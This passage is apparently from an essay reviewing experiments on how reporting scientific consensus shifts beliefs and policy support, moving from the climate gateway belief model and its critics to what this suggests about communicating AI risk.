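The researchers then estimated how far a change in one answer went with a change in the next. Each extra point of perceived agreement went with 0.15 of a point more belief in a human cause. Each point of that belief went with 0.13 of a point more worry, and each point of worry with 0.19 of a point more support for action. Multiplying along this route gives the effect at the far end:

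12.8 × 0.15 × 0.13 × 0.19 ≈ 0.05 points of support

The message can also affect support by other routes, such as the direct one from belief in a human cause. Together, all the routes in the model raise support by about half a point out of 100. At that rate, a person who went from thinking no scientists agreed to thinking all of them did would become about four points more supportive.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach ran a much larger replication, with 6,301 Americans, in *The Gateway Belief Model* (2019). They disguised its purpose by also asking about drunk driving, the Apple Watch and a new Star Wars film. Half the participants read the 97 percent statement, believing it had been picked at random from a database of media statements, while the other half sorted words.

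| Change from first answer to second | Saw the message | Control group | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated share of scientists who agree (0 to 100) | +16.81 | +0.62 | 0.88 |
| Belief that global warming is happening (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.08 | 0.14 |
| Belief that people are causing it (1 to 7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.23 |
| Worry (1 to 7) | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.11 |
| Support for public action (1 to 7) | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

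The effect on support (0.09) is about a tenth of the effect on perceived agreement (0.88). If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message scores above 81 percent of the control group on perceived agreement and above 54 percent on support, where 50 percent would mean no effect.

People in the control group, who had only sorted words, also became more worried, perhaps because the first round of questions had made them think about the climate. Nearly two-thirds of the rise in worry among people who saw the message would apparently have happened without it.

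Misinformation seems to have the opposite effect from consensus messages. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, reanalysed two experiments in which 207 and 755 Americans saw climate misinformation. It lowered their estimates of scientific agreement, and lower estimates were associated with weaker support for action. This fits the oil industry's expectation that paying a few visible dissenters would be worthwhile, though party cues, which these experiments didn't test, probably influenced opinion more.

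### Kahan's objections

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people's values affect their view of scientific evidence, thought the original result was a statistical artifact. In *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017), he went back to the 2015 data and compared people who had seen the message with people who hadn't. The two groups did not differ significantly in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. He argued that van der Linden and colleagues had left out this comparison and that a badly specified model had hidden the lack of a difference.

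He objected that the researchers had randomised who saw the message, but not whose perceived agreement rose or by how much. They could therefore be confident that the message raised perceived agreement, but someone in an obliging mood might give higher answers to every question the second time, and the model could then show a causal chain that didn't exist.

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, replied that the message had influenced key beliefs directly, and that their theory required only an indirect effect on support. An effect that shrinks at every step can be real and still be too small to show up as an overall difference among 1,104 people. That is true, but it is also a reason not to claim the effect until a larger experiment finds it.

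The 2019 replication was that experiment, and it settled part of the dispute. With a proper control group of more than 3,000, the message raised Americans' support for action. Kahan was still right that the 2015 data gave little ground for claiming this. He had also questioned whether the effect was big enough to matter, and an increase of 0.08 on a seven-point scale doesn't resolve that doubt.

More broadly, he argues that when Americans tell a pollster whether they believe in human-caused warming, they are often saying which political side they are on, not what they know about the science. Some of the large effect at the first step, on perceived scientific agreement, may show only that people can remember a number, because participants read the figure of 97 percent and had to say a few minutes later what percentage of climate scientists agreed.

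Kahan also objected that if people judge evidence by whether it suits their group, conservatives should dismiss a message about climate scientists, and it might even harden their views. The experiments have mostly contradicted this prediction. Republicans raised their estimates of scientific agreement more than Democrats in 2015, and conservatives raised theirs more than liberals in 2019. But conservatives had more room to increase their estimates, which started at an average of 62 percent, compared with 76 percent for liberals.

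van der Linden and colleagues suggest that admitting what scientists think doesn't threaten anyone's identity, because it leaves people free to keep their own politics. This is plausible, and it may also explain why the later steps are so weak. A person can accept that 97 percent of climate scientists agree and go on thinking that they are wrong. In the 2019 experiment, conservatives' larger shift on what scientists believe produced only a very slight extra shift in what they believed themselves.

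Kahan also pointed out that Americans' knowledge of the consensus had hardly changed in a decade, despite efforts to publicise it. In April 2014 only 12 percent of Americans knew that at least nine in ten climate scientists agreed. Van der Linden and colleagues answered that earlier campaigns had reached too few people and had competed with a great deal of misinformation. They accepted that a controlled experiment might overstate a message's effect in ordinary life, where people also hear the other side.

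### Other countries and other messages

Most of the early experiments took place in the United States. So did 18 of the climate experiments in a 2022 meta-analysis by Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues, which combined the results of many experiments. In that analysis, messages had an average effect of 0.56 on perceived consensus, but effects of only around 0.1 on people's own views. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, Kerr and Wilson found that telling people what scientists thought about genetically modified food also changed people's own opinions, by changing their estimate of the consensus.

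*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Večkalov and colleagues, 2024) recruited 10,527 people, largely through social media, and randomly assigned them to the 97 percent message, a longer message or a control text. The effect was 0.47 on perceived agreement, 0.10 on belief in a human cause, 0.06 on belief that the climate is changing and 0.05 on worry. The effect on support for public action was 0.02, and the statistical evidence slightly favoured no effect.

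The participants weren't typical of their countries. Two-thirds had a university degree, and on average they already thought 85 percent of scientists agreed. A less educated group might have learned more from the message. The samples also varied in size, from 634 people in Germany to 9 in Lebanon. But the effects shrank in much the same way as in the American experiments, which makes the general pattern hard to doubt.

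The longer message added that 88 percent of IPCC authors in a survey considered climate change a crisis. It did no more than the short one to raise people's worry, support for action or belief that there is a crisis. Participants already had a fairly good idea of that figure. Večkalov and colleagues also suggest that it may have been too low to persuade anyone, since earlier research found that even a little dissent among scientists can weaken a message.

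They also qualify the good news about conservatives. People on the right corrected their estimates more, as in the American experiments, because they started further from the truth. But if two people both began by guessing 75 percent, the one on the left would probably move more. So political identity does seem to reduce how much people correct their estimates, as Kahan would expect, but not to make them move in the wrong direction.

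National differences in the effect on policy views are less certain. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024), a consensus message raised support for climate policy by 9 percent in Romania and lowered it by 5 percent in Canada. But comparing many messages in many countries will turn up some large differences by chance, and Večkalov and colleagues found no sign that the effect on support varied between the 27 countries they studied. It would take more than one experiment to show that Canadians react badly to hearing about a consensus.

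*The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), a preregistered replication in China, reported more favourable results. It concluded that consensus messages could increase public support for action there. People who said that global warming had affected them less were more likely to adjust their estimates to match the consensus.

### Consensus in the news, and how long it lasts

Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) tested whether a statement about the 97 percent consensus among scientists works inside a news article. They randomly assigned 1,048 people to read an article about climate change, the same article with the consensus statement added, the statement alone, or neither. The statement raised people's estimates of scientific agreement about as much inside the article as on its own, but it had no effect on any of their other attitudes to climate change.

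Readers finished the article knowing more accurately what scientists thought, which was the reporter's aim. A campaigner would be disappointed if those readers still opposed a carbon tax, but a newspaper needn't be, because the case for reporting a consensus rests on its being true.

*Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) found that when Americans hear how far climate scientists agree, they revise their views of the scientists as well as of the climate. Agreement makes experts look competent, so repeatedly showing a field in dispute might make its experts look less competent, even if the dispute is honest. Koehler's film study found a hint of this. People who had read conflicting reviews of all ten films were less certain that reviews could tell them how good a film was.

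Večkalov and colleagues cite follow-up experiments that could still detect the effect on perceived agreement days and weeks later. They expect each repetition to have less effect, because people who have already heard the figure have less to learn from it. But a second message can be useful where people also hear contrary claims. An experiment that presents a single message and asks questions immediately afterward can't show whether a shift in belief or worry as small as 0.1 lasts for months.

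The largest recent American study to compare consensus messages with other climate messages is *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). It tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 people. Six changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, with similar effects among supporters of both parties. None persuaded people to give more money to an environmental cause. According to ScienceUpFirst's piece of the same title, the most successful message combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates that undermine it.

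That combination is close to what the BBC and other newsrooms eventually did when they reported the consensus and told audiences why they wouldn't stage a debate about it. A gain of a few percentage points is worth having from something so easy to do, but it is far too small to support the view that better reporting in the 1990s would have transformed climate policy.

### What researchers have tested on AI

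No one seems to have published an experiment testing whether people's beliefs change when they are told how many AI experts expect a catastrophe, or what happens when they learn that AI experts disagree about it.

The closest evidence concerns AI's benefits rather than its risks. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments based on the gateway belief model. Consensus messages raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree, which made them more hopeful and more favourable towards AI used for good causes. These changes in turn increased support for AI research and willingness to spread the word. Hope explained more of the effect among people who thought scientists worked well together, while beliefs explained more among people who thought they didn't.

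So the first steps of the chain can work for AI, but the effect on support was indirect, the same kind of result that Kahan criticised in 2015. Persuading people to feel hopeful about a good cause is also easier than persuading them to take extinction seriously.

Research on warnings about AI has mostly tested arguments and headlines. The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Nate Soares tried to persuade an audience at greater length in March 2026, when he spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments raised by Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department for 35 minutes, and then took questions from the audience.

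About 180 people came to the event, and 89 filled in matching surveys before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

| How much they already knew about the subject | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
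|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The gradient looks much like the climate results, in which people who knew least about the consensus learned the most from hearing about it. The last row is based on only two people. Everyone in the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and half of them did not complete both surveys. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, and the two people on stage, Soares and Kestin, also wrote the study. There was no control group, and the word-sorters of 2019 show how easily worry can rise between two rounds of questions.

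Even a flawless version of this survey would be weak evidence about consensus reporting, because the audience heard an hour of reasons. A consensus message gives people no reasons and has to rely on their trust in the experts' judgement.

### What the climate results suggest about AI

There is less agreement to report on AI risk than on climate change. A message saying that 97 percent of climate scientists agree leaves little room for doubt, while AI researchers hold what Field calls "dramatically different views" of the risk. If 88 percent agreement added nothing to the climate message, a much narrower majority seems unlikely to do better. Reporting that 70 percent of AI researchers want society to give safety research a higher priority might change people's views a little. A figure on extinction could easily give readers the fairly accurate impression that nobody knows.

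Consensus messages about AI could also make people less worried. Climate messages increase concern because people underestimate how many scientists agree, but many people may already be more worried about AI than the experts are. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which American voters considered large-scale risks from AI likelier and more damaging than experts did. In a German survey of 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic experts, described in PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, the experts saw less risk and more benefit. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 percent agreed with that year's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

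The effect would depend on what each reader already believed. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 47 percent of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 percent or more. That figure would alarm a reader who had guessed one researcher in ten and reassure a reader who had guessed nine in ten. Reporting the median answer of 5 percent instead might move the same reader in a different direction.

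Climate and AI also differ in how much people trust the scientists, which matters because people who take a consensus as a guide are relying on the experts' competence. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists*, used a panel of American adults to compare opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. AI scientists were rated lowest, largely on questions about prudence. That might weaken a reassuring message more than an alarming one, since a person who thinks AI scientists are reckless has little reason to be reassured by them. In the 27-country experiment, distrust of climate scientists didn't stop people from correcting their estimates of the consensus, but most of those people weren't also being asked to change their minds about something the scientists had made.

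AI looks easier than climate in one respect, because readers with no party line on it have less reason to resist an unwelcome figure. Walter and colleagues found that politics divided people's opinions about AI scientists less than their opinions about climate scientists, and Walter told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". This advantage may be temporary. The panel's answers end in 2025, before super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, and Americans' views of climate science also became more partisan as politicians took up the subject.

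An inexpensive experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would first ask people to estimate the share of AI experts who see a serious chance of catastrophe. They would then show one group the 47 percent figure, a second the median of 5 percent, a third two experts disagreeing, and a fourth nothing about experts. They would ask the same people again a month later to see whether any effect had lasted.
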